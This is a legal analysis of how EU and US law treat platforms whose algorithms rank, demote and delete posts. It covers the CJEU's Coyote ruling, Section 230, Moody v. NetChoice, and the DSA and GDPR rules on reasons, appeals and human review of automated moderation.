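The hosting exemption assumes that a platform stores other people's posts without much influence over them. Software that ranks, recommends and deletes posts gives the platform a great deal of influence, often without any employee seeing the posts. In 2026, European courts began to treat this influence as a reason to withdraw the exemption. Most American courts regard ranking, recommending and deleting posts as ordinary publishing, which a federal statute shields, and the Supreme Court has indicated that some of it is constitutionally protected speech.

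### The neutrality test

In Google France (2010), brand owners such as Louis Vuitton complained that sellers of imitations had bought their trademarks as search keywords, so that searches for the brands also produced advertisements for the imitations. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that Google could use the hosting exemption if its role was neutral, meaning that its conduct was "merely technical, automatic and passive" and it neither knew nor controlled the information it stored. *When Hosting Becomes Doing* (Baneke, Wolters and Ciusca, 2026) calls neutrality the deciding criterion.

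Google's software ranked the advertisements partly by what each advertiser paid. The CJEU did not think that charging for the service or matching keywords to searches was enough to give Google an active role. It told the French courts to consider Google's role in writing the advertisements or choosing the keywords. In L'Oréal v eBay (2011), it held that a marketplace takes an active role if it promotes sellers' offers or helps improve their presentation. In YouTube and Cyando (2021), it held that YouTube did not lose the exemption merely by indexing videos automatically, recommending them according to users' preferences or running software to detect copyright infringements.

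Article 6 of the DSA preserves the exemption. Where someone claims damages, the host must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. The exemption does not apply when the user acts under the host's authority or control, as an employee might. The condition that the host must not control the information itself comes from the case law and from recital 18, an explanatory passage at the start of the DSA, rather than from Article 6.

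Under Article 7 of the Digital Services Act, a company does not lose its exemption from liability solely because it investigates and removes illegal content diligently and in good faith, or because it takes the measures that the law requires. The older e-Commerce Directive has no equivalent provision.

### A warning app for drivers

Coyote System, a French company, runs a navigation service that relays users' reports of roadside police checks to other drivers. A French decree lets the authorities forbid such services from relaying these reports for a limited time and in a limited area, for example during a criminal investigation. Coyote challenged the decree, arguing among other things that it merely hosted its users' reports and that the ban amounted to general monitoring. The CJEU's Grand Chamber, which hears the court's most important cases, decided the case on 16 June 2026 together with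 WebGroup Czech Republic, a dispute over French age checks for pornographic websites.

The court's reasoning, as ACA-Europe's *Monthly case law digest June 2026* (2026) summarises it, has three steps:

1. Knowledge and control are separate grounds for refusing the exemption, so a company that controls stored information cannot use it even if automation keeps the company from knowing what the information is.
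2. A company can exercise control through an algorithm that fixes in advance the conditions for showing information. It need not intervene again to promote, change or delete anything.
3. An algorithm gives this control if it goes beyond "mere categorisation and indexation" and determines under what conditions, how and in what order of priority the information appears.

The judgment also contains a qualification that the digest leaves out. Lexgo's *Online platforms responsible for content selected by algorithms* quotes the court as referring to an algorithm that a company uses "in its own interest or that of its service". *CJEU clarifies the limits of the hosting safe harbour for online platforms*, by the Irish law firm Matheson, relies on this phrase to read the ruling narrowly. It also notes that the court cited YouTube and Cyando with approval, and concludes that basic recommendations remain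 neutral. Conventus Law's *The end of the hosting defence as we know it* suggests instead that any automatic recommendation or moderation system may now end the exemption.

The phrase about the company's interest will probably not separate many cases, because a recommendation that pleases a user also keeps her on the service, so nearly every algorithm serves its operator's interest. The distinction between indexing and prioritising is more useful. State of Digital Publishing, a trade website, gives two examples that stay close to hosting: showing all posts by one user and showing all posts from the past 24 hours. In both, anyone who knows the rule can predict the result, and the company has not judged which posts deserve attention.

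The court held that the ban on general monitoring does not apply to a company that loses the exemption, because the ban protects hosts. Matheson concludes that the ban is not a separate protection for every platform. These platforms would still have some defence against sweeping filter orders, since the SABAM and Poland judgments also rested on users' freedom of expression, which doesn't depend on how a company ranks posts.

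The French decree could be lawful even if Coyote was a host, because the authorities would define which reports to block and software could block them without anybody reading the messages. The CJEU could therefore have upheld the decree without the passage on algorithms, so its choice to decide that point is notable.

### Gambling videos and false advertisements

A month later, the CJEU applied the other ground, knowledge. The court's press release, *Multimedia platforms* (2026), reports that the Italian communications regulator AGCOM fined Google Ireland €750,000 in July 2022 over YouTube videos that promoted online gambling. Italian law forbids such promotion. The videos came from the YouTube Partner Programme, under which Google shares advertising revenue with creators. To join, creators must reach set numbers of subscribers and viewing hours, according to PPC Land's *EU court blocks Google's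 hosting defense in 750,000 euro gambling case*. Google also examines the channel's main theme, its most viewed and newest videos, and its metadata.

In AGCOM v Google Ireland, the court held that Google's examination of its partner's channel gave it knowledge of the channel's essential content, so it could not claim the exemption for the partner's videos. This reasoning is convincing for a channel devoted to gambling, because knowing the channel's theme is enough to know the problem. It is less convincing for a cooking channel whose owner defames a rival in one video out of 300, because Google would know that the channel was about food but would not know about the defamation. The ruling may also discourage vetting, since a company that paid creators without looking at their channels would know less. Article 7 would help little, because it protects searches for illegal content and Google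 vets partners largely for commercial reasons.

The first prominent application to social media came on 16 September 2026, when the Frankfurt Regional Court ruled against Meta. Fraudsters had used a financial portal's brand and its founder's name and picture in advertisements for dubious investments. Nicolas (2026) reports in *Meta haftet für Fake-Werbung auf Facebook und Instagram* that the portal and its founder sent Meta almost 260 reports in August 2024 alone. Identical or equivalent advertisements kept reappearing, and some stayed online for up to 62 days.

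Meta told the Frankfurt Regional Court that an automated auction decides the order and timing of advertisements, based on bids and a quality score. To calculate the score, software looks for features such as too much text in the picture or sensational language. Meta described this as a purely formal check and said that advertisers choose their own audiences. The judges replied that no advertiser can be sure of winning, and that Meta controls who sees what because it designed the procedure that distributes the places (quoted in Albrecht 2026, *LG Frankfurt a.M.: Betreiber eines sozialen Netzwerkes haftet für sog. Scam-Ads*). They reached the same conclusion about ordinary posts, because Meta's ranking software determines which feeds a post appears in and when. They also held that the Coyote ruling applies to Article 6 of the DSA.

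Meta must stop the advertisements, pay for future damage from equivalent ones and disclose the revenue it earned. The judgment was not yet final when these reports appeared, and Meta was considering its legal options, according to ZDFheute's *Meta haftet für Fake-Werbung auf Instagram und Facebook* (2026).

In *European Courts Set a Dangerous Precedent for Platform Liability*, Johnson (2026) objects that companies do not review the content their algorithms rank. Johnson argues that treating ranking as evidence of knowledge would in effect require a platform to know about everything illegal on its service. Johnson also fears that small businesses would lose an affordable way to reach customers, and wants the authorities to pursue the fraudsters. Johnson writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank.

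Johnson's first objection misreads the ruling, because the judges relied on control and did not find that ranking gave Meta knowledge. The practical concern remains, though, since Meta could now be liable for an advertisement that nobody has reported. The judges did not need to rule so broadly on these facts. Meta did not act quickly when it took 62 days to delete a reported advertisement, so it might well have lost much of the case under the older rule. The judges' view of the auction is also hard to reconcile with Google France, where Google's software, too, placed advertisements according to criteria that Google had set.

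A company that loses the exemption is not automatically liable. The claimant must still establish a legal wrong under national law, and Matheson lists fault, causation and illegality as points a platform could contest. Establishing a wrong is fairly easy when a false advertisement exploits a real person's face, but would be much harder for a claimant who blames a feed for her depression.

### Three automated choices

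A **spam filter** is the easiest case in practice, but it fits awkwardly with the wording of the Coyote judgment. Suppose a forum receives 10,000 posts a day, filters out 3,000 as spam, and shows the rest in chronological order. The filter fixes in advance the conditions that determine whether a post appears, which sounds like control. But almost every open service filters spam, so on this reading the exemption would protect almost nobody.

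The forum probably remains neutral towards the 7,000 posts, because the filter gives none of them priority over another. *YouTube and Cyando* supports this, since using detection software did not give YouTube an active role. Article 7 also protects the filter insofar as it looks for fraud and other illegal content, although it does not clearly protect the removal of tedious but lawful advertising. The forum's position would weaken further if its filter classed every link to a competitor as spam.

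**A classifier that demotes borderline posts** puts the platform at greater risk of losing its exemption. If a platform reduces the reach of anything scoring between 0.60 and 0.95 for "promotes terrorism", the Belgian user's clip, at 0.83, stays online but few people see it. Dreyfus' *Online platform liability and algorithms* (2026) lists demotion alongside publication and promotion as signs of control. This follows from the court's words, because demotion lowers a post's priority. Oddly, a person whom the clip defames could then argue that the platform had lost its exemption by showing the clip to fewer people.

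Article 7 refers to detecting and removing illegal content, and most borderline content is lawful. A cautious company might therefore delete the clip, which is worse for the speaker but closer to the article's wording. A sensible court would avoid this incentive by asking whether the algorithm gave the post more reach than neutral storage would have, but the Coyote judgment does not make that distinction.

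A ranked feed comes closest to what the Frankfurt court described. Suppose a user follows 300 accounts that together publish 1,000 posts a day, and she reads 100 of them. In a chronological feed, which 100 she sees depends on when she looks, whereas in a feed ordered by predicted engagement, it depends on the company's formula. The formula effectively hides the other 900 posts from her. The court relied on this contrast with chronological services.

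Many feeds fall between these two. Sorting by number of likes follows a rule that users can check, yet it favours some posts over others. Search results depend on the user's query but also on the company's idea of relevance. Under Recital 22 of the DSA, recommending posts according to users' preferences does not by itself give a host specific knowledge of illegal content. But the CJEU has now made control a separate ground for losing the exemption, so the recital may no longer be enough to protect a personalised feed. If a platform offers both a chronological and a ranked feed, its exemption from liability for a defamatory post could depend on which feed delivered it.

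### Very large platforms and Article 7

Baneke and colleagues see an inherent tension between the neutrality test and the duties of very large online platforms. The DSA expects these platforms to adapt their moderation and recommendation systems to reduce systemic risks. In doing so, a platform decides which posts people see, and the more thoroughly it complies, the less neutral it looks.

Under Article 7 of the DSA, a company cannot lose the liability exemption solely because it takes measures to comply with EU law, which include demoting posts when the DSA requires it to reduce a risk. The protection is uneven, because a small forum that demotes the same posts voluntarily has no such duty. Coyote and AGCOM interpreted the older directive, so the CJEU has yet to decide how Article 7 limits them.

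The word "solely" in Article 7 leaves the main problem unsolved. For example, a simplified feed might score each post by predicted interest, then subtract a penalty for risk. Post A scores 0.9 for interest and has a penalty of 0.5, leaving 0.4, so it appears below Post B, which scores 0.5 and has no penalty. Article 7 covers the penalty but not the prediction of interest, which the company uses to keep people reading. In the Frankfurt judges' view, that prediction alone gives the company control. Article 7 therefore ensures that a platform does not lose its exemption because of a legal duty, but it offers little protection to a platform whose feed already ranks posts for profit.

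The DSA's structure is a stronger argument against the broadest reading. The DSA defines an online platform as a kind of hosting service and regulates platforms' recommender systems in detail. If ranking stopped a service from being a host, the largest social networks would fall outside duties that legislators wrote for them. A court can avoid this by treating them as hosts for those duties while denying them the exemption. It could also limit Coyote to services like the warning app, where drivers rely on the app's warning more than on the user who sent the report, whereas a reader of Facebook can usually see who wrote a post.

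EFF expects that companies without the exemption would monitor more and remove lawful speech to avoid legal risk. Balkin's account of collateral censorship supports this prediction. But companies could also offer plainer feeds and lose some revenue, and it is too early to know which response will be more common.

### Section 230's two shields

In 1995, a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be sued as the publisher of a user's accusations against a brokerage firm, because Prodigy had promised to control its message boards and used screening software and volunteer leaders to do so. Four years earlier, a court had ruled for CompuServe, a rival that did not review what it carried. A company could therefore reduce its legal risk by not moderating at all. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, which contains two protections from liability.

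The publisher shield in subsection (c)(1) bars treating a service as the publisher of its users' posts. Courts have often applied it to removals as well as to posts left up, because deciding what not to publish is a publisher's job.

The moderation shield, in subsection (c)(2), protects a service that in good faith restricts access to material it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material. It also covers companies that supply filtering tools to others. In 2023, a federal judge in California relied on this shield to dismiss a lawsuit in which the Republican National Committee complained that Gmail had sent its fundraising emails to spam.

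Neither of Section 230's immunities requires a service to be neutral. A service may remove posts because it dislikes their politics and still be immune for those it leaves up. Article 7 of the DSA also addresses the Prodigy problem, that moderating can make a service liable for what it leaves up, but it protects only moderation that targets illegal content or fulfils a legal duty.

Section 230 does not mention recommendations, which hardly existed in their present form when Congress passed it in 1996. In 2023, the Supreme Court heard a case about YouTube's recommendations but, as Johnson notes, declined to decide whether the statute covers them.

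### Moderation as expression

In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws to stop large platforms from suppressing political views. The Texas law barred them from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint. Trade associations, including NetChoice, challenged both laws under the First Amendment. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court set aside both appeals court rulings because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion nevertheless explained how the First Amendment applies to Facebook's main feed and YouTube's homepage.

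Her argument compares a feed with a newspaper's opinion page. Editors who choose among other people's articles create an expressive product, and a government may not force them to include articles they have rejected. Facebook also decides what its collection will contain when it removes or demotes posts under its own standards, even though it includes most of what users send. Texas could not override those choices to create what it considered a better balance of views.

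The opinion does not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour and ignore any content standards. Justice Samuel Alito and two colleagues regarded the whole discussion of feeds as non-binding because the court had already sent the cases back.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority but raised a doubt about automation. If people at a company decide that certain messages are hateful and build an algorithm to find them, the algorithm carries out their choice. She asked what would follow if the owners instead "hand the reins to an AI tool" and tell it to remove hateful content. If a language model decides what is hateful, it is unclear whether any person with First Amendment rights has chosen to exclude a particular message.

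Her question becomes practical when a language model applies a written rule. Meta's long written policy records many human choices, and a model that follows it carries out those choices. A one-line instruction to delete hate leaves nearly all the choices to the model. The case is harder when a model receives the long policy but its verdicts largely don't depend on it, as happened in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues when two rules required opposite verdicts. The company would then have made a choice that did not determine the result.

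### Anderson and the courts that disagree

Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old in Pennsylvania, died in 2021 after imitating a "Blackout Challenge" video, in which people choke themselves until they faint. TikTok had recommended the video on her For You page. Her mother sued, and a trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230. In Anderson v. TikTok (August 2024), the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit revived much of it. Its reasoning runs as follows:

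1. Section 230 protects a service only against liability for information that others provide.
2. According to Moody, a platform expresses itself when it compiles other people's speech according to its own judgement.
3. TikTok's algorithm makes such a compilation when it decides what to recommend.
4. The recommendation is therefore TikTok's own speech, and Section 230 does not protect it.

The court stressed that the girl had not asked for the video. If she had found it through the search function, TikTok might have looked more like a repository of other people's material.

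The last step is the weakest. A newspaper that selects a reader's letter expresses its own judgement and also publishes the reader's words. If the letter is defamatory, the newspaper is liable as a publisher, and Section 230 protects online services from this kind of liability. An act can therefore be expressive and still publish somebody else's information. The third step is also open to dispute, since the Court in Moody did not address feeds that respond only to behaviour, and how far TikTok's feed does so is a question of fact. The claim is more persuasive where the recommendation itself causes the harm, as it arguably did when TikTok showed the challenge to a child.

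Other courts rejected Anderson's approach in 2025. In M.P. v. Meta, the daughter of a pastor whom Dylann Roof murdered in a Charleston church in 2015 argued that Facebook's algorithm had helped radicalise Roof. The Fourth Circuit held in February that arranging and displaying other people's content is part of publishing, whether or not software does it, and that Section 230 therefore barred her claims.

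In July, a New York appeals court voted three to two to dismiss claims against several social media companies over the racist murder of ten people in a Buffalo supermarket. The majority reasoned that Section 230 protected the companies' recommendations if they were publishing, and the First Amendment protected them if they were the companies' own speech. It described this as "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose". The First Amendment argument goes too far as a general rule, since newspapers have First Amendment rights and still pay damages for defamation.

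Courts have taken up the questions that Moody left open. In September 2025, the Ninth Circuit refused to block most of a California law that restricts personalised feeds for children, partly because whether such a feed expresses anything depends on how its algorithm works. In May 2025, in a case about a teenager's suicide after conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, a federal judge in Florida drew on Barrett's concurrence and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech. The case differs from moderation because chatbots write their own text, but it suggests that judges will require companies to prove that a human choice lies behind an algorithm's output. Since the August 2026 ruling against Meta on appeals, a company in the Ninth Circuit may also have to go through a trial before an appeals court considers its Section 230 defence.

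### One choice under two systems

| Automated choice | EU hosting exemption | Section 230 | First Amendment protection against a law that forbids the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Probably kept | Covers both the posts it blocks and those it misses | Likely if it applies the company's standards |
| Demotion of borderline posts | Doubtful, especially where no legal duty requires it | Probably covers it | Strong after Moody |
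| Feed ranked by predicted engagement | Lost on the Frankfurt judges' reading | Kept in the Fourth Circuit, doubtful in the Third | Open, because Moody set aside feeds that respond only to behaviour |

EU and US law differ most on demotion. In the EU, a platform that lowers a post's priority under its own standards risks being treated as in control of the post. In the United States, the same act is evidence of editorial judgement, which a state may not override. The Third Circuit comes closest to the European position because it also holds a company responsible for what it selects. However, it bases this responsibility on the company's right to speak, while the CJEU bases it on the company's power over other people's speech.

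Under the Coyote judgment, a company would not regain the exemption by handing decisions to a language model, because it does not matter whether anybody at the company sees a post. In the United States, if Barrett's doubt prevails, a company that did the same could lose its constitutional protection but keep its immunity under Section 230.

Companies therefore have reason to describe the same software in opposite ways. In Moody, NetChoice, whose members have included Meta, defended feeds as the product of editorial choices. In Frankfurt, Meta called its quality check purely formal and denied judging whether advertisements were reliable or accurate. Both descriptions may be true, since one concerned the main feed and the other an advertising auction. Still, a claimant in Europe can quote the American argument as evidence that the company controls what its algorithm selects, and an American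 state can quote the European one as evidence that the algorithm expresses nothing.

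## Reasons, appeals and human review

Suppose YouTube lowers its removal threshold to 0.80, and its software deletes the Belgian user's clip, which scored 0.83. The deletion is a mistake, because the clip is lawful satire and YouTube's rules allow it. Regardless of who would have been liable for the clip, the DSA requires YouTube to apply its terms fairly, tell the user why it acted, hear her complaint, and cooperate with an outside body if she turns to one. EU privacy law adds a right concerning decisions made by software alone.

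### Fair application of the terms

Under Article 14 of the DSA, a company's terms must describe its moderation rules and tools, including any algorithmic decision-making and human review. Article 14(4) requires the company to enforce those terms in a diligent, objective and proportionate manner, with due regard to users' fundamental rights, such as freedom of expression.

YouTube may still ban more than Belgian law does. Article 14(4) mainly affects how it enforces the ban. Objectivity implies treating a private user's clip of the parade the same as a broadcaster's. Proportionality implies that YouTube should consider a warning screen or an age limit before deleting a video. Diligence plausibly also applies to the choice of threshold. If YouTube's own tests showed that a third of the videos removed at 0.80 were satire or news, and it kept the threshold anyway, it would struggle to show that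 its enforcement was diligent.

It is less clear whether a single mistake breaches the article. If it did, no company could lawfully use software or human reviewers, since both make mistakes. Under the more workable reading, compliance depends on how carefully the company runs its system, and the complaint procedure handles individual mistakes. But to prove a breach, a user would then need evidence about thousands of other removals, which only YouTube has.

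### The statement of reasons

Article 17 gives her some information about her own case. YouTube must tell her:

- what it did to the clip, and for how long and in which countries;
- the facts it relied on, including whether it acted on a notice or on its own initiative;
- whether software detected the clip, and what part software played in the decision;
- which law or term the clip broke, and why;
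- how she can contest the decision.

The statement of reasons must be clear, and specific enough for the user to use the available remedies effectively. The duty to give reasons covers demotion and account suspension as well as deletion. It does not apply to removals that a public authority ordered, or to high-volume deceptive commercial content such as spam.

If YouTube tells her only that her video "violated our policy on violent extremism", she knows which rule it applied but not what to contest. If it explains that software recognised the group's emblem between seconds 14 and 52, found no sign of criticism or satire, and deleted the clip without human review, she can reply that the criticism is in the voice-over. Article 17 does not oblige YouTube to disclose the score, the threshold or the type of model, and she hardly needs them to make that argument. A fluent explanation may still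 misstate the reason for the decision, particularly if a language model wrote it afterwards.

Many users get the vaguer kind of message. *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that Meta suspends the accounts of organisations and individuals, often queer and progressive ones, without clear reasons, and that critics accuse it of censorship. A week earlier, Meta's suspension of the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement against President Trump, had made headlines. Such suspensions could result from political bias, a faulty classifier or a campaign of false reports. Without specific reasons, neither the account holders nor anyone else can tell which.

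### The complaint to the company

Article 20 gives the user at least six months to complain to the platform, electronically and free of charge. If her complaint shows that the clip broke no rule, YouTube must restore it without undue delay. Under Article 20(6), qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and platforms may not leave those decisions to software alone. Micro and small enterprises are exempt from Article 20.

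This rule excludes a system in which one model deletes a clip and another rejects the complaint. But a company could have one supervisor oversee fifty reviewers, each confirming a model's recommendation every ten seconds, and still argue that people had decided every case.

A reviewer also needs to hear the user's side. In October 2025, the European Commission provisionally found that Facebook's and Instagram's appeal procedures did not let users add explanations or supporting evidence. A reviewer who sees only the clip and policy that the software used has little reason to reach a different result.

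Companies can plausibly argue that they receive too many uploads for people to check each one, but not that they receive too many appeals for people to review. Users filed 165 million internal appeals in the DSA's first two years, or about 226,000 a day across all platforms. At two minutes each, reviewers would need about 7,500 hours a day, or fewer than 1,000 eight-hour shifts. At ten minutes each, they would need about 4,700 shifts. An industry of this size could afford either number, though some languages and legal questions would need scarcer staff.

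The clip normally stays offline while YouTube considers the complaint, since the DSA does not require platforms to restore posts in the meantime. The delay may not matter to the user if the clip is general satire, but if it comments on last night's parade, a correct decision in three weeks will be of little use to her.

### Outside dispute bodies

If YouTube rejects a user's complaint, Article 21 of the Digital Services Act lets her take the dispute to any suitable body that a national regulator has certified. YouTube pays the body's fees if she wins, and she pays little or nothing if she loses. The body should normally decide within 90 days. YouTube must engage with it in good faith but doesn't have to follow its decision, and the user can still go to court.

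Appeals Centre Europe checks whether a platform followed its own policies, taking human rights into account. It does not handle disputes about illegal content, so the Belgian user could use it only because YouTube cited its own rule. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), the centre received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, about 12,400 of them eligible. It issued about 10,300 decisions, after 65 days on average.

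| What the user disputed | Eligible disputes | Decisions after seeing the content | Platform's decision overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of an account | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Removal of a post | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Refusal to remove a post | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |

The centre made 72% of its decisions without seeing the content, because the platform had not sent it. In such cases it usually decides for the user by default. A default decision does little for the user, since nobody independent has examined the post and the platform can ignore the result. Suspended users fare worst, although many have lost contacts or income. In about 97% of their eligible disputes, the centre had not been able to review the suspension by the end of March. Some platforms said they could not find the content, and others sent only the text of the user's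 profile.

The procedure can work when a company cooperates. In December 2025 a Czech photographer disputed Facebook's removal of an artistic nude in which both nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require. The centre found no violation and recommended restoring the picture for adults only, which Meta did in March 2026. The centre also overturned 22 of the 36 removals it reviewed under platforms' rules on dangerous organisations, the kind of rule applied to the Belgian clip. That sample is small.

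Demand has since grown quickly. The centre received 43,000 disputes between October 2025 and September 2026 and overturned 74% of the decisions it could review, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). The increase from 59% could reflect a larger share of fraud cases rather than worse moderation. Fraud became the most common subject of eligible disputes from April to September, and the centre had already overturned 80% of the decisions to leave reported scams online in the earlier period.

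The centre asked Google, which owns YouTube, for more than 850 pieces of content that year and received two. The Belgian user's YouTube clip is no longer public, so the centre would almost certainly have to decide her case by default.

Nobody outside the companies knows how often platforms carry out the decisions. The centre told RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, that platforms had accepted some of its decisions and in the other cases had "either rejected our decisions or not responded at all". It said that in most of those other cases, the content it had found to break the rules stayed online.

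Article 21 also has a built-in bias towards users, because they choose the dispute body and may bring more cases to one that often sides with them. The centre's record is somewhat reassuring, since it upheld 65% of the suspensions it could examine. A greater weakness is that the company under review controls the evidence. Regulators could remedy this without making decisions binding, by treating repeated failure to send content as a breach of the duty of good faith. Platforms, dispute bodies, regulators and the Commission are now discussing best practices, and the centre insists that platforms already have to send the content.

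### Decisions by software alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice treats this right as a prohibition, so it applies even if the person never invokes it. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights.

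The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, accepted in its consultation draft of *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025) that some content removals could affect a user significantly. Under its older general guidance, effects may be significant if they are prolonged, change a person's circumstances or lead to exclusion. Suspending a channel whose income covers someone's rent would qualify, but deleting one clip by a hobbyist might not.

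According to the draft, a decision is still solely automated if a person takes part but has no meaningful influence, or "draws strongly" on the software's recommendation. The phrase comes from a 2023 judgment on SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it in refusing credit. By analogy, if a YouTube reviewer sees "promotes terrorism, 0.83" and confirms the deletion because of that number, Article 22 still applies despite the reviewer's involvement.

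This reading alarmed companies, and several respondents to the consultation objected to applying Article 22 to the automated removal of illegal content. Businesses and their associations submitted 18 of the 33 responses. The EDPB adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) on 17 September 2026. The guidelines now recognise content moderation as a matter of substantial public interest and treat the DSA as providing suitable safeguards for users, as EDPB (2026) explains in its report on the consultation.

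Moderation can now fit the exception for decisions that a law authorises. The recognition of a public interest also eases the stricter rule in Article 22(4) on decisions that use sensitive data, such as political opinions or religious beliefs. A clip that mocks an armed group may well reveal its author's politics. Without a public-interest ground, a company would need explicit consent from almost everyone who posts about politics or faith before software alone could delete their posts.

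The concession also gives the DSA's safeguards more weight. If the exception depends on them, a company that sends empty statements of reasons or lets software decide complaints may breach the DSA and also endanger its permission to automate under the GDPR. This is clearest for notices of illegal content, because the EDPB's report refers to the article on such notices. Most removals rest on a company's own terms, and it is less certain that the DSA authorises software to make those decisions alone. A company could rely on the GDPR's contract exception, but it would have to show that full automation was necessary and, under Article 22(3), let the user ask for human intervention.

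The GDPR also gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. In a 2025 case about an Austrian credit check, the Court of Justice held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, and that showing how different data would have changed the result may be enough. YouTube could meet that standard for the Belgian clip by running its system again without the voice-over and telling her the result.

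### A hidden restriction on X

In October 2023 Danny Mekić, a Dutch technology researcher, posted on X about the European Commission's campaign for a law against child sexual abuse material. X's automated systems associated the post with such material, and X restricted his account, making it harder for other users to find. He could still log in and post, and X did not at first tell him about the restriction. He sued, and the Amsterdam District Court ruled in his favour twice in July 2024.

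The ruling on the DSA and Mekić's contract depended partly on a term that let X limit access to its service for any reason. Mekić was a paying subscriber, and the court found the term unfair to consumers. It also held that X's explanations were too vague to satisfy Article 17 of the DSA. X had breached Article 12 as well, which requires a contact point that doesn't rely solely on automated tools, because Mekić had received only standard replies to his questions.

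In the GDPR ruling, the court treated the restriction as a solely automated decision that significantly affected Mekić, partly because he used the account for his work. It ordered X to give him meaningful information about how the system made the decision.

Every later protection depends on the user knowing about the restriction. The Belgian user can see that her clip is gone, but if YouTube had only stopped recommending it, she might have blamed a dull title. Article 17 covers such restrictions, but it works only if companies disclose them, and Mekić discovered his only because he investigated. Appeals Centre Europe began to accept disputes about demoted content only in March 2026. The EDPB's final guidelines go further, as they do not rule out that a recommender system's choice of what to show could itself be a "decision" under Article 22. If courts adopted that view generally, platforms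 would have to explain a vast number of rankings that nobody regards as penalties, so courts will probably limit it to serious effects.

### What the Transparency Database records

Because one person's statement of reasons cannot reveal a pattern, the DSA requires all but the smallest online platforms to send each statement, without personal data, to the Transparency Database. The European Commission opened the database in September 2023, and researchers can download it. For each decision, the platform records, among other things, the type of restriction, the ground, whether software detected the content, and whether the decision was fully, partly or not automated.

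Kaushal and colleagues, in *Automated Transparency* (2024), analysed 131 million statements from November 2023. They found some gains in transparency, but concluded that the database's structure left platforms too much discretion over what they disclosed. Drolsbach and Pröllochs examined 156 million statements from the database's first two months and found that TikTok reported over 350 times as many decisions per user as X. Software detected and decided most cases across the platforms, but X reported that it used no automation. Papaevangelou and Votta point out in *Trading nuance for scale* (2025) that X's transparency reports contradict this.

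X also leaves decisions out of the database. Trujillo and colleagues found that it had filed about 466,000 statements, while its own report listed over two million actions, so at least three in four actions were missing. X files statements only for illegal content that somebody has reported, which would produce such a gap. A journalist who relied on the database would wrongly conclude that X moderates little and entirely by hand.

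Tessa, Amram and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation*, review other faults that earlier studies found. Platforms tended to cite a breach of their terms without identifying the term. They rarely filled in the field for a link to the rule and mostly left out the explanation of why content was illegal. The form had no field for actions against an account, so platforms filed these under "other". Platforms also do not have to report a post's language, as Papaevangelou and Votta note, which makes it impossible to check whether software treats Arabic and Dutch speakers alike.

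Facebook and Instagram already marked none of their decisions as fully automated in the database's early months. The GDPR may help explain why companies would prefer this answer, since a company that ticks "fully automated" supplies evidence that Article 22 applies, while ticking "partly automated" commits it to nothing. No study has shown that this is Meta's motive, and a company might sincerely regard a decision as partly human because its staff wrote the rule. Regulators could settle the matter by defining "partly automated" decisions as those in which a person looked at the post.

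Tessa and colleagues propose two checks. The first would compare the database with each platform's own reports, which would reveal contradictions but not which figure is right. The second would rebuild statements from the moderated posts and compare them with those the platform filed, using the access to platform data that Article 40 of the DSA gives regulators and approved researchers. Only the second check could show that a stated reason was false. At the European Commission's workshop on 2 December 2026, the Commission and the platforms discussed data quality and inconsistencies between the database and the reports, and the platforms committed to publishing the most accurate data possible.

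### What makes review meaningful

Article 20(6) and Article 22 both depend on meaningful human involvement. EU privacy regulators' general guidance, which the EDPB's draft quotes, requires oversight by someone with "the authority and competence to change the decision" and excludes token oversight. For moderation, this implies a reviewer who understands the language of the post, sees the whole post and the user's explanation, has time to consider them, and can reverse the software's decision without being penalized.

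Time is the easiest of these conditions to check. The Belgian clip lasts two minutes, so a reviewer who closes the case in 30 seconds has not heard most of the voice-over. According to Gillespie, contract reviewers have often had only seconds for each complaint. Paul Barrett's *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (2020) puts Facebook's workload at about three million items a day for 15,000 reviewers. That is 200 items per person, or less than two and a half minutes per item in an eight-hour shift without breaks. Mark Zuckerberg had conceded that reviewers made the wrong decision in more than one case in ten. These figures predate language models, which now handle many of the easy cases. The remaining cases are harder, so a fair target for time per decision should now be higher.

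The rate at which reviewers reverse the software's decisions is an ambiguous measure of their influence. Suppose they reverse 1% of automated removals. If 1% of the removals were mistaken, the reviewers may have caught every mistake, but if 5% were, they missed at least four in five. A company can tell these cases apart by slipping posts it knows to be harmless into the queue, each with a false recommendation to remove it, and counting how many the reviewers decide to keep.

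### How well people check machines

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of using one's own judgement. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research in 2010, much of it on aviation and process control. They found the bias in both novices and experts, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it.

In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. Doctors with years of training and a patient's health at stake would seem less likely to defer than a contract moderator with a quota. There is some evidence from moderation too. In the experiment by Sekwenz and colleagues,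 a single wrong recommendation misled many of the lay volunteers, though they were reporting posts and had no experience of moderating them.

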